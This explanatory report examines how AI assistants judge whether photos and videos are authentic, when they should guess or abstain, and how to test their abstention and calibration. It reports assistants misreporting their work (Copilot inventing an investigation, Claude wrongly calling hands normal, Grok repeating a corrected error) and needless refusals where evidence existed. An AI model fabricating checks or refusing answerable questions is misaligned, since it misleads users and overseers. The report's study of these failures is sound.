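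Participants relied on the labels even though many doubted them. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% thought they had seen an unlabelled AI image and 49% thought they had seen a real photograph with a label. Neither had happened, although the questions may have suggested the idea. Labels had no measurable effect on people's confidence in their answers. General scepticism about AI won't necessarily protect an assistant's users from a specific wrong answer.

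### Does it help to sound less sure?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an assistant's stated uncertainty makes people rely on it less when it is wrong about a photo, video or recording, or whether people read "I can't tell" as "probably fake". *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of how people judge deepfake videos with sound, says that controlled experiments still need to establish whether showing uncertainty helps. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) includes a design for an experiment in which some people would be told that an AI-labelling system makes mistakes, but it reports no results from human participants.

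The closest evidence comes from the headlines on which ChatGPT 3.5 gave an unsure answer. Belief in the two false ones rose by 9 points, while DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in the 13 true ones. People therefore don't seem to have taken "unsure" to mean "false" and, if anything, took it as mild support. The wording may explain the rise, because these replies often repeated the claim after "It is possible that" and only then stated that ChatGPT had no information. The rise could also be due largely to the particular stories, since only two of the headlines were false.

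The way an AI shows uncertainty in a written answer affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods. Marking individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, but no better at catching its errors. Rating the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking the relations within an answer made people click links or search the web less often, perhaps because the answer looked as if someone had already checked it.

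In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. People rejected 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its correct advice, so they were right only 64% of the time, less often than if they had always agreed. Displays with more detail made them agree more often but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

Sources have helped people judge an AI's answers better than explanations have. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether answers came with an explanation and whether they had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, which fits the portrait test, where a model's reasons mostly followed its verdict. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. For a photograph, a link to the original would let users check the AI's answer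 themselves.

Telling people how accurate an AI is can also help. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who relied on a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, but their performance recovered when the researchers disclosed its accuracy. An assistant could only disclose its accuracy if its maker knew it for the type of picture in question, and it varies widely from one image generator to another.

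### The case for answering

If an assistant declines to judge a picture, the user still has to decide whether to believe it. People's accuracy varied widely in the tests described earlier, and in one test they did little better than guessing. Users are also unlikely to have a fact-checker to ask.

They may also go elsewhere. A participant in *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an assistant designed to admit when it lacked an answer, said that if it kept doing so, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Going elsewhere could help if the person ran a reverse image search, but they could also ask a more confident chatbot or trust the replies under the post.

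Most people dislike refusals, even when the alternative is a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 answers to general-knowledge questions. They were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Adding a short explanation raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when two of the 18 answers were refusals, but made no clear difference when four were. Occasional refusals didn't make people think the assistant's other answers were more accurate, so people may give an assistant little credit for being cautious.

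How people react when an AI sometimes abstains also depends on who is asking. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that advised on only some financial decisions (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*). People who considered themselves experts followed its advice more often than when it always advised, while others tended to follow it less. If the same is true of pictures, an assistant that abstains could lose the trust of the people who most need its good answers.

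But an answer helps only if the assistant judges better than the user would. A rough calculation shows how much better it has to be. In the month-long study, people who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in 81% of conversations, and people who started out right stayed right in 99%. The calculation assumes that a wrong AI is equally persuasive, that its mistakes are unrelated to the user's, and that the user alone is right 60% of the time.

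| How often the assistant is right | How often the user is right after asking |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 92% |

The last row is close to the 90% that people reached in the original dialogue experiment. To break even, an assistant must be right about as often as the user is alone, so an assistant that is right 75% of the time would help this user but harm a user who is already right 85% of the time.

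GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about 75% in the EviScene test of news images, even without search. Many people would probably judge such images better after asking an assistant. The case for asking is much weaker with video. University of Florida (2026) reports that detection tools may now beat people on still images of faces, but that people still do better on deepfake videos. ChatGPT failed more than 90% of the time on the unlabelled Sora clips in NewsGuard's test, so a user who believed its answers would have done better by guessing at random.

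## Should an assistant give a verdict, decline, or report what it checked?

An assistant may judge news photographs better than the person asking but videos worse, and it often can't tell how reliable its judgment of a particular item is. Its developer therefore has to choose whether the assistant should always give its best guess, always decline to judge authenticity, or report the checks it made and conclude only what they support.

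OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example of a similar choice. A user uploads a blurry picture of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI marks both a guess that the pill is ibuprofen and a flat "I can't answer that" as violations. The approved reply explains that the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine.

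### Always give a best guess

One argument for guessing is that users have to decide anyway. If an assistant judges some kind of picture better than they do, its guess helps even without an explanation. The assistant can also be honest about its uncertainty, as in "I think it's fake, but I'm mostly going by the hands."

Grok, which rarely abstains, comes closest to this policy in practice.

Developers can also end up unintentionally with an assistant that guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace part of the problem to tests that score models only on accuracy. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and loses nothing if it is wrong. A company that picks its models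 by such scores will tend to pick the ones that guess.

An assistant that beats the user on one kind of picture may do worse on the next, which weakens the argument for guessing. The hedge also tends to get lost, because someone who wants to win an argument can screenshot "I think it's fake" and crop out the part about the hands.

### Never judge authenticity

*Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) quotes Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethics researcher, who says people must never use chatbots to verify facts. He compares a chatbot to a "friendly pathological liar", which may not always lie but always could. He argues that chatbots generate content whether it is true or false, and that telling one it is wrong doesn't change its training. Grok's answers about Mariam Dawwas, the nine-year-old girl in Gaza, fit his description, because Grok admitted its mistake and repeated it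 the next day.

Statements from some developers also lend some support to a flat rule against giving verdicts. OpenAI told Chomnalez and Marchl in January 2026 that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, though its spokesman didn't address their question about why ChatGPT so rarely tells users this. Anthropic says the same of Claude. A flat rule would also be easy to learn. The assistant would have no reason to invent a reverse image search, and nobody could cite its false alarms to discredit a genuine photograph.

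But de Diesbach's argument is strongest against an assistant that answers from memory. If an assistant finds the photograph on a news agency's website and links to it, the user can compare the two pictures without trusting the model's training. OpenAI's statement concerns only whether AI made an item, so it doesn't cover the Glasgow clip, which was a genuine video with a false caption.

Verification specialists use chatbots to suggest where a photo was taken, which doesn't require a verdict on whether it is authentic. An investigator can treat a suggested town as a lead and check it against maps and street pictures, so a wrong guess wastes a few minutes. But most people who ask "is this real?" under a post probably take the reply as the answer.

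A narrower rule, never to judge from looks alone, avoids most of these objections. Google Messages works roughly this way. Android users can press and hold a supported photo and tap "Info" to see how it was created and edited (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). The app doesn't label photos as real or fake. However, it has nothing to show for files without Content Credentials, which probably include most of the pictures people doubt.

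### Report the checks and conclude only what they support

Google built its check into Gemini and suggests that people upload a video and ask, "Was this generated using Google AI?" The check can answer that question, unlike "is this real?" In Google's sample reply, Gemini reports a SynthID watermark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds, so the user learns which test Gemini ran and where in the file it found something.

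OpenAI kept its checker on a separate web page, but other developers can connect it to their own assistants. OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives an example of what an assistant would get back. The checker finds a trusted credential that OpenAI issued, with the model's name and the time of creation, but no SynthID watermark. An assistant that told the user only "no watermark found" would be accurate but badly misleading, because the credential is strong evidence that OpenAI's tools processed the file.

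An assistant that can't run such checks misses a lot of evidence. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reports that over 100 billion images and videos have a SynthID watermark. On 7 October 2026, Google also launched a standalone checker that covers its own AI and its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The checker probably covers OpenAI's images, since OpenAI adopted SynthID through a partnership with Google.

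The most serious objection to this policy is that assistants misreport their checks. Copilot made up an investigation of an earthquake photo, and Gemini gave The Intercept three incompatible accounts of one picture. Telling a model to list its checks might produce longer inventions. Developers could reduce the problem by having the product display each tool's result, and the searches the assistant actually ran, in a box that the model can't edit. The model would still explain what the results mean.

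Reporting what was checked also makes the reply longer, and many people want a yes or a no. A list of checks may also make a weak conclusion look well researched. Nobody seems to have tested such reports on people judging photos, so the case for them rests on indirect evidence, such as the finding that clickable sources, which bare verdicts and "I can't tell" replies don't include, helped people judge an AI's answers.

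### What developers tell their models about uncertainty

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks five outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't tell a model when to answer, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Both sets of invented scores below are consistent with it:

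| Outcome | Equal steps | Harsher on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2 | 2 |
| Hedged and right | 1 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −3 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −12 |

Suppose the question is whether a picture is AI-generated. One of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right. If the scores are evenly spaced, a model gets the best average score by confidently giving the likelier answer, even if it is only slightly likelier. With the harsher scores, it does best by abstaining when that answer has less than a 75% chance of being right, hedging between 75% and 90%, and sounding confident only above 90%. An assistant that always guesses and a very cautious one could therefore both follow OpenAI's ranking.

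Other advice in OpenAI's Model Spec favours caution. OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. A model that isn't confident enough should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should normally express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. That seems right for pictures, because some models' stated confidence has been a poor match for their accuracy.

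In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for an unfamiliar word's MD5 hash, a short code that a program computes from text. In the approved reply, the assistant says it isn't sure and recommends a program that computes the hash. Checking for an invisible watermark is similar because it is also a job for a dedicated program.

OpenAI's Spec also discourages vague hedging. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI wants the model to give the reasons that reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed them, rather than reply that it's hard to say and all speculation. An assistant asked about a doubtful photo could likewise give the available evidence and say what remains unconfirmed.

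OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", on 18 August. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Being truthful about what the model does rules out claiming a search that never happened. Another value, human agency, involves helping people to understand and choose for themselves, which is a reason to link to the original picture as well as giving a verdict. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

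Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also contrasts the Spec's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model trained to be honest in general still has to work out what honesty requires when someone uploads a suspicious photograph. Anthropic's warning to developers about AI images is more specific, but Claude doesn't always act in line with it.

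### Two pictures from September 2026

On 24 September 2026 President Trump hosted a state dinner at the White House for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The next morning an altered photograph was circulating in which Elon Musk appeared to be balancing cutlery on his finger at the table. The original, which Kevin Dietsch took for Getty Images, was widely available online. The altered version was easy to believe because footage from March 2025 had shown Musk doing something similar at another dinner with Trump. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked four assistants about it.

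Earlier that month, Novak (2026), in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, had looked into a picture that appeared to show Trump kissing an aide on a golf course. He concluded that it probably wasn't real. The assistants gave these answers:

| Assistant | State dinner (altered) | Golf course (probably AI-generated) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Real | Not reported |
| ChatGPT | Fake | Leaned towards real |
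| Gemini | Not authentic | No SynthID, but might be AI-generated |
| Copilot | Not enough evidence | Leaned towards real |
| Claude | Not reported | Leaned towards real |

Grok's reason for accepting the dinner picture was that "the people, clothing, room, and moment all line up with the documented event". They would also line up in any altered copy of a genuine photograph, so Grok was treating evidence that the dinner took place as evidence that nobody had edited the picture. When Novak asked why Musk was holding his cutlery like that, Grok explained it as a casual gesture, though that detail should have raised doubts.

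Gemini got the right answer and pointed to the same detail, describing the fork and spoon as "warped and fused", which a user could check by zooming in. However, a warped fork doesn't show how much of the scene is genuine, and a user who read only that the photo wasn't authentic might have concluded that the dinner never happened. Dietsch's photograph shows that the dinner was real and lets anyone see what somebody changed.

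The golf-course picture was harder. Claude listed several signs pointing to a real photo, including natural background blur, consistent lighting, and hands and fingers that were "anatomically consistent". Blur and lighting are weak evidence, because a good generator gets them right. Novak zoomed in and saw what looked like six fingers on the woman's hand, so the statement about the hands was apparently false. Dedicated detectors didn't help either, and some suggested that the picture was real.

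Even the extra finger didn't prove the picture was fake, because a blurrier copy was also circulating. Someone could have run that copy through an upscaler, a program that enlarges a picture and fills in missing detail, and the upscaler could have added the finger. Novak thought it more likely that the sharper picture came first and that people blurred it to hide its flaws. If an upscaler did add the finger, it would no longer be evidence of a fake, but there would still be no evidence that the kiss happened.

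Gemini gave the most careful answer of the four. It checked for one company's watermark, didn't find it, and didn't treat that as proof that the photograph was real. But the user learned little from being told that the image "might be AI-generated".

Copilot had better grounds for a verdict on the dinner picture, whose original could be found, than on the golf-course picture, where it had only visual cues. Yet it declined to judge the first and leaned towards "real" on the second. The best-guess policy also worked poorly. ChatGPT was right about the dinner and probably wrong about the golf course, and a user couldn't have known which answer to trust.

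### What a good answer contains

The two cases suggest six things for an assistant to do:

1. **Say which question it is answering.** Whether the state dinner happened, whether somebody altered the picture and whether AI made all of it are separate questions.
2. **Search for the original.** It should search with the picture itself, because a search based on a description of the dinner would also find reports that seem to confirm the fake.
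3. **Run the available signal checks.** These include looking for Content Credentials and for any watermark that it has the means to detect.
4. **State what it did and didn't do.** If it had no reverse image search, the user needs to know that nobody has looked for an earlier copy.
5. **Give a conclusion and its strength.** "Altered", "probably AI-generated" and "I can't tell" are all acceptable if the evidence supports them.
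6. **Say what would settle the matter.** This might be the original file, the first post or another photograph of the same moment.

The reply should start with the conclusion, since some people will read or quote only the first sentence. It can also leave out steps that add little, such as a watermark check once the assistant has found Dietsch's photograph. On X, "Altered. Here is the Getty original", with a link, would be enough.

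An assistant's conclusion shouldn't depend on what the user seems to want. OpenAI tells its models that the facts in an answer shouldn't change with the wording of the question. Someone who writes "this is obviously fake, right?" should therefore get the same finding as someone who writes "can you believe he did this?"

Here is a good reply about the dinner picture, from an assistant that can search by image. This reply and the ones after it are invented.

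> Somebody has altered this picture. The dinner was real, but your copy doesn't match the photograph that Kevin Dietsch took for Getty Images on 24 September. The differences include Elon Musk and Tim Cook's face. I found the original with a reverse image search and compared the two. Here is the link so you can compare them yourself. I didn't check for a watermark, so I don't know which program made the changes.

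A bad reply could be wrong:

> Yes, it's real. The White House held this dinner on 24 September, and the guests and the room match news reports.

Or it could be useless:

> There isn't enough evidence to say whether this picture is real.

For the golf-course picture, suppose that a reverse image search finds several copies but no photographer or agency. A good reply would be:

> This is probably AI-generated, but I can't confirm it. The woman seems to have six fingers on one hand. A blurrier copy is also going around, and software could have added the extra finger when sharpening it, though this seems less likely. I found no photographer or news agency behind the picture, and no other photo of the same moment. It has no SynthID watermark from Google's AI, but another company's tool could have made it. The earliest copy or the original file could settle this. For now, I wouldn't treat the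 picture as evidence that anything happened.

And a bad one:

> This looks like a genuine photograph. The lighting is consistent, the background blur is natural, and the hands look normal.

The good reply depends on noticing the finger, and the assistants that leaned towards "real" don't seem to have noticed it. An assistant that sees nothing wrong still shouldn't answer "real". It should say that it found no source for the picture and sees no obvious flaw, but that a good fake might not have one. It should conclude "I can't tell", which is less informative than "probably AI-generated" but much better than what Claude said. The last sentence of the good reply would still apply, and may be the most important for the woman in the picture.

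### A private picture with no public record

Searching online usually doesn't help to authenticate a private picture. A landlord might send a former tenant a photo of a burn on a kitchen worktop and try to keep €600 of the deposit. The tenant doesn't remember any burn and asks an assistant whether the photo is real. Finding no copies online wouldn't be evidence either way, because nobody would expect a landlord's photo of a kitchen to be there. GPT-5 mistakenly treated a failed search as a sign of fabrication when it assessed the Reuters photograph of Gaza.

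A good reply would be:

> I can't tell from this photo whether the burn is real. I don't see signs of editing, but a good edit might not leave any. I checked the file for signals from Google's and OpenAI's tools and found none, which I'd also expect from an ordinary phone photo. I didn't search the web, because a private photo probably wouldn't be there. Do you have pictures from the day you moved out? If one shows the same part of the worktop without a burn, it will help you more than anything I can see here. You could also ask the landlord for the original file, a photo from another angle and a chance to look at the worktop before you agree to pay.

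One bad reply would reassure the landlord:

> The photo appears authentic. The edges of the burn are irregular and the shadows are consistent, with no signs of AI generation.

Another would encourage the tenant to make an accusation:

> I found no record of this image online, which suggests that it may be AI-generated.

The good reply gives the tenant something to do without reaching a verdict. It also focuses on whether the tenant caused the burn. The landlord might have photographed a real burn in a different flat, or one that was there before the tenant moved in. An AI detector can't rule out either possibility, but the move-out pictures might.

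Asking for the original file also has a technical purpose. OpenAI advises people to check the original export where possible and not to crop or convert an image first, because those changes can destroy the signals. An assistant should ask before it sends a private picture to another company. OpenAI says it doesn't store files uploaded to its checker unless the law requires it, and doesn't train models on them. Other services may have different rules, and a user may not want a picture of a child or an injury to leave the conversation at all.

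### When declining is the wrong answer

An assistant should answer "not enough evidence" only when the available evidence is insufficient, not just the evidence it collected. Either Copilot didn't search for the dinner picture or its search missed a widely available photograph. Either way, the user learned nothing about the picture and may have thought the question was open. An assistant that can't answer because it has no search tool should say so and tell the user how to run a reverse image search.

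An assistant also makes a mistake if it declines to say anything because one part is uncertain. It may be unable to tell whether somebody has retouched a video but still know that the video is three years older than the event in the caption. Most users would find the date more useful.

Some refusals are biased. If an assistant readily identifies fake pictures of celebrities but declines to discuss photographs of dead civilians, its caution benefits people who want those deaths ignored. OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar point about controversial subjects in general, describing refusal to discuss a polarising event as "itself a form of agenda". If an assistant abstains, it should be because the evidence is poor, and it should require equally good evidence whichever side a picture helps.

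Sometimes a user has to act before anyone can establish whether an image or recording is authentic. Someone who uploads a screenshot of an evacuation order needs to know whether to leave, and replying "I can't verify this image" could delay them. The assistant should look for the order on the emergency service's website. If it can't find one, it should say so, give the service's phone number, and point out that leaving because of a false order is usually much less dangerous than ignoring a real one.

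An answer of "I can't tell" can also go out of date. An assistant that can't judge an image in the morning may be able to by evening, once the photographer has published the rest of the set or a fact-checker has found the earliest post of the image. It should search again when the next person asks rather than repeat its earlier reply. It can also suggest that the first user check back: "I found no original as of 9 a.m. on Friday, so it's worth asking again later today."

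## How can this behaviour be tested?

In NewsGuard's test of Sora videos, Chomnalez and Marchl counted declining to answer as a failure, because it didn't inform users that the video was AI-generated. Suppose two assistants judge the same 40 fake videos, and both correctly call three of them fake. The first says the other 37 are real, while the second says it can't tell. Under that rule both assistants fail 92.5% of the time, although only the first has misled anyone.

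The two assistants would get different scores if a right answer added a point, a wrong answer subtracted one and an abstention counted as zero. The first would score 3 − 37 = −34, and the second would score +3. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, scores models this way and scales the result to run from −100 to 100.

Chomnalez and Marchl give only combined failure rates, so readers can't tell how many of ChatGPT's 37 failures were false assurances and how many were refusals. In one reply, Gemini said it couldn't run an AI detection scan on an uploaded video. If it gave no verdict after that, the test counted an honest answer as a failure.

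Another problem is that an assistant can do well on a test with only one kind of item by giving the same answer every time. Always saying "fake" would have earned a perfect score in NewsGuard's test of fakes, and always saying "real" would have avoided every false alarm in Columbia Journalism Review's test of genuine photographs. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions on which abstaining is always right, so a program that always abstained would get full marks.

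Penalising errors doesn't solve this unless the test also includes both real and fake items:

| Assistant | Score on 40 fakes | Score on 40 genuine items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "fake" | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| Always says "real" | −40 | +40 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In each group, 30 right, 4 wrong, 6 abstentions | +26 | +26 | +52 |

### How much should a wrong answer cost?

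A penalty of one point is fairly mild. An assistant gains from answering whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for stricter tests. If an assistant should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. That makes the penalty 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

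It also proposes stating the threshold in the question, as some school exams do. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one may each be right for a different penalty for wrong answers, and their ranking depends on a penalty that neither was given. Few tests do anything like this. Of ten popular evaluations the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that such a test does more damage when developers also use it for training, because the model then learns directly from the scores to guess.

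An authenticity test could ask the assistant about each item at all three thresholds. As the threshold rises, the assistant should answer less often and make fewer mistakes when it does. At 90%, no more than about a tenth of its verdicts should be wrong. The test also needs a run that asks only "is this real?", because people who ask that under a post don't state a threshold, and an assistant might be careful only when a tester warns it about penalties.

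### Measuring errors, confidence and coverage

Testers should report false alarms (genuine items called fake) and misses (fakes called real) separately. Each rate can be calculated with or without the items on which the assistant abstains. Suppose an assistant sees 100 genuine photographs, calls 64 real and 6 fake, and abstains on 30. Its false-alarm rate is 6% of all the photographs, but 8.6% of the 70 it judged. The first figure is how often someone with a genuine photograph gets a wrong answer. The second is how often the assistant is wrong about a genuine photograph when it does give a verdict. An assistant can lower the first just by abstaining more, so testers should publish both, along with coverage, the share of questions on which it gives a verdict.

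*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of written knowledge, shows why tests should count refusals to answer separately from errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the items correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30% and Gemma on 59%. Llama declined to answer most of the rest. Models can also be too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined to answer about half the questions.

A very low error rate can be a sign that a model knows little. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives the lowest hallucination rate in an earlier 2026 ranking on *AA-Omniscience*, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined most questions. In Artificial Analysis' current version of the ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, at 79%, but a Gemini 4 model has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

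If an assistant gives a probability that an item is fake, testers can also use the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability that an item is fake and the outcome, which is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine item. Lower scores are better. Saying "90% likely to be fake" scores 0.01 if the item is fake and 0.81 if it is genuine. Saying "50%" every time scores 0.25, so an assistant that averages above 0.25 would do better by always saying "50%". Assistants also score better when they report their confidence honestly. If 70% of a group of similar pictures are fake, an assistant that says "70%" for each will average 0.21, while one that says "100%" will average 0.30.

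Calibration error measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy. Testers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose an assistant claims 95% confidence in 60 answers and gets 48 (80%) right, and claims 70% confidence in another 40 and gets 28 (70%) right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. A low calibration error isn't enough by itself, because if half the items are fake, an assistant that says "50%" every time has no calibration error, yet its answers don't help anyone tell real items from fake ones.

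Plotting accuracy against coverage shows whether an assistant knows which of its answers to keep. Testers rank its answers from most to least confident and work out the accuracy of the top quarter, the top half and so on. These two invented assistants are both right on 75 of 100 items:

| Answers kept | Assistant D | Assistant E |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 25 | 96% right | 76% right |
| Most confident 50 | 90% right | 76% right |
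| Most confident 75 | 84% right | 76% right |
| All 100 | 75% right | 75% right |

If a developer wanted verdicts to be right 90% of the time, D could achieve this by answering half the questions and abstaining on the rest. E's confidence is almost no guide to whether its verdicts are right, so making it more cautious would mean it answered fewer questions while improving its accuracy very little.

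Calibration is harder to test because assistants usually express confidence in words. In Columbia Journalism Review's test, models that correctly recognised a genuine photograph often said "likely" or "appears to be". Testers can ask the assistant for a number afterwards, but users see the words, so it would be worth also having ordinary people rate how sure the replies sound and checking those ratings for calibration.

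### What two abstention tests found

In 2026, two research teams published tests of whether models abstain when pictures, sounds and words don't support an answer. Neither team tested questions about authenticity, but their methods and some of their results are useful here.

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez started with a video, a sound recording and a written description of the same thing, such as a barking dog. They then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Each of the 4,080 resulting items had a multiple-choice question about the original subject, with an option to abstain. Two people independently judged whether the evidence supported an answer, and a third settled disagreements.

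The human judges hardly ever abstained while at least one of the three sources was intact, and abstained about 98% of the time when none was. The ten models made mistakes in both directions. With ordinary prompts on the AI-generated material, they abstained this often:

| | Two sources replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20.0% | 59.6% |
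| Phi-4 | 10.1% | 18.4% |

Gemini 2.5's average confidence was still 96.9% when all three sources were wrong. Asking models to reason step by step reduced unnecessary abstention, but it also cut Gemini 2.0's abstention on the hopeless items from 81% to 51%.

The models also relied heavily on the written description. Replacing it lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, while replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 and replacing the sound had almost no effect. An assistant that relies on text this heavily could follow a false caption even when the clip contradicts it. These are older models, though, and newer ones may weigh the evidence differently.

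The human standard would need some changes to suit authenticity questions. The judges could usually answer with two sources replaced, because the remaining one still pointed to one of the options, but someone checking a viral video would want to be told that the sound and caption don't match it. The multiple-choice format also raised the models' scores. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two models, accuracy fell by 25 points even on intact items.

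Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, took questions about scientific figures and long documents and made about half of them unanswerable. They covered part of a figure, hid the page with the answer, added a contradictory caption, or changed the question so that it asked about something that wasn't there. They scored the two halves separately. These are some of the results for documents:

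| Set-up | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 67.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warned about wrong answers | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| The same, with a second copy checking the answer | 45.4% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 62.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, with low-confidence answers treated as abstentions | 61.7% | 58.6% |

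A warning raised Claude's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 17% to 71% and lowered its accuracy on the others by less than three points. GPT-5's abstention rate rose slightly more, from 2% to 59%, when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and the researchers discarded answers rated 3 or lower. Both models could therefore tell, to some extent, when they were likely to be wrong, but usually answered anyway when the researchers simply asked the question. The GPT-5 result is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on the test itself.

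Another method was to ask Claude each question ten times and abstain if no answer got a majority. On scientific figures this did slightly worse than abstaining at random. An assistant may make the same mistake every time, so testers should check that agreement between repeated answers predicts accuracy before using it as a measure of confidence.

Claude's abstention rate depended heavily on the kind of missing evidence. With a warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 86.4% of the document questions whose evidence the researchers had removed, but only 37.6% of those with contradictory evidence. On scientific figures, it abstained 78.5% of the time when the question no longer made sense and 26.2% when part of the picture was missing. I expect assistants to abstain too rarely on photographs that have lost their metadata, because those photographs still look complete.

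Madhusudhan and colleagues automatically kept an altered question only if two AI models agreed that it was unanswerable. This may have removed some of the questions that are hardest for models to recognise as unanswerable, so the problem could be worse than they reported.

Their basic method is to give an assistant the same item with and without a piece of evidence and see whether its answer changes as it should. This would work well for authenticity, with one addition. A question about a missing page has no right answer, but a photograph that nobody can verify is still either genuine or fake, so an assistant can guess correctly without good grounds. An authenticity test therefore has to record both whether the verdict was true and whether the evidence supported it.

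### A test set for authenticity

The items should cover each way that a picture, video or recording can mislead, as well as genuine material:

| Items | Where to get them | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | People who made the recording and can supply the original | False alarms |
| Generated | Several current generators, with and without watermarks | Misses |
| Altered | Small edits, each paired with its original | Whether the assistant can tell the two apart |
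| Miscaptioned | Genuine items with a false place, date or event | Errors that a real-or-fake score leaves out |
| From the last day | News agencies, witnesses and viral posts | Answers given before a fact check exists |
| Private | Pictures taken for the test and never published | Whether the assistant treats a failed search as evidence of a fake |

Each miscaptioned item should also appear with its true caption, or an assistant could score well by rejecting every caption. Tests should report video and audio results separately, because good results on photographs could hide poor performance on both in a combined average.

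Testers should make four versions of each file: the original, a copy without metadata, a screenshot and a heavily compressed copy. Before questioning the assistant, they should run the available watermark and credential checkers on every version to learn which signals survive. An assistant that can read a signal should be more confident when the signal is present. Claiming to have found a signal that is gone is a serious error, even if the assistant's verdict is right.

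A test needs many genuine items to show that an assistant rarely calls them fake. If an assistant makes no false alarms on ten genuine photographs, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 genuine photographs with no false alarms. Asking about 30 photographs ten times each isn't a substitute, because an assistant that misjudges a photograph once is likely to misjudge it again.

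The test would have 300 genuine, 300 generated and 300 altered items, plus the genuine ones again with false captions, making 1,200 items and 4,800 files. The equal groups wouldn't match the mix people ask about, but they would give a reliable error rate for each kind of item, and readers could combine those rates for whatever mix they think likely.

When an item is less than a day old, testers often won't know whether it is authentic. They can save the assistant's answers and score them once somebody has traced the material. Some items will never be resolved, and those are probably the hardest, so testers should report how many they left out. Recent events are worth including because an assistant may not know that they happened, and may therefore call genuine footage of them fake. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test by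 Wired in which some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, including "That didn't happen".

### Changing the question

Testers should ask the assistant about a sample of the items in several ways: "Is this real?", "This is obviously fake, right?" and "Can you believe he did this?" They should then measure the share of items on which the verdict changes with the wording.

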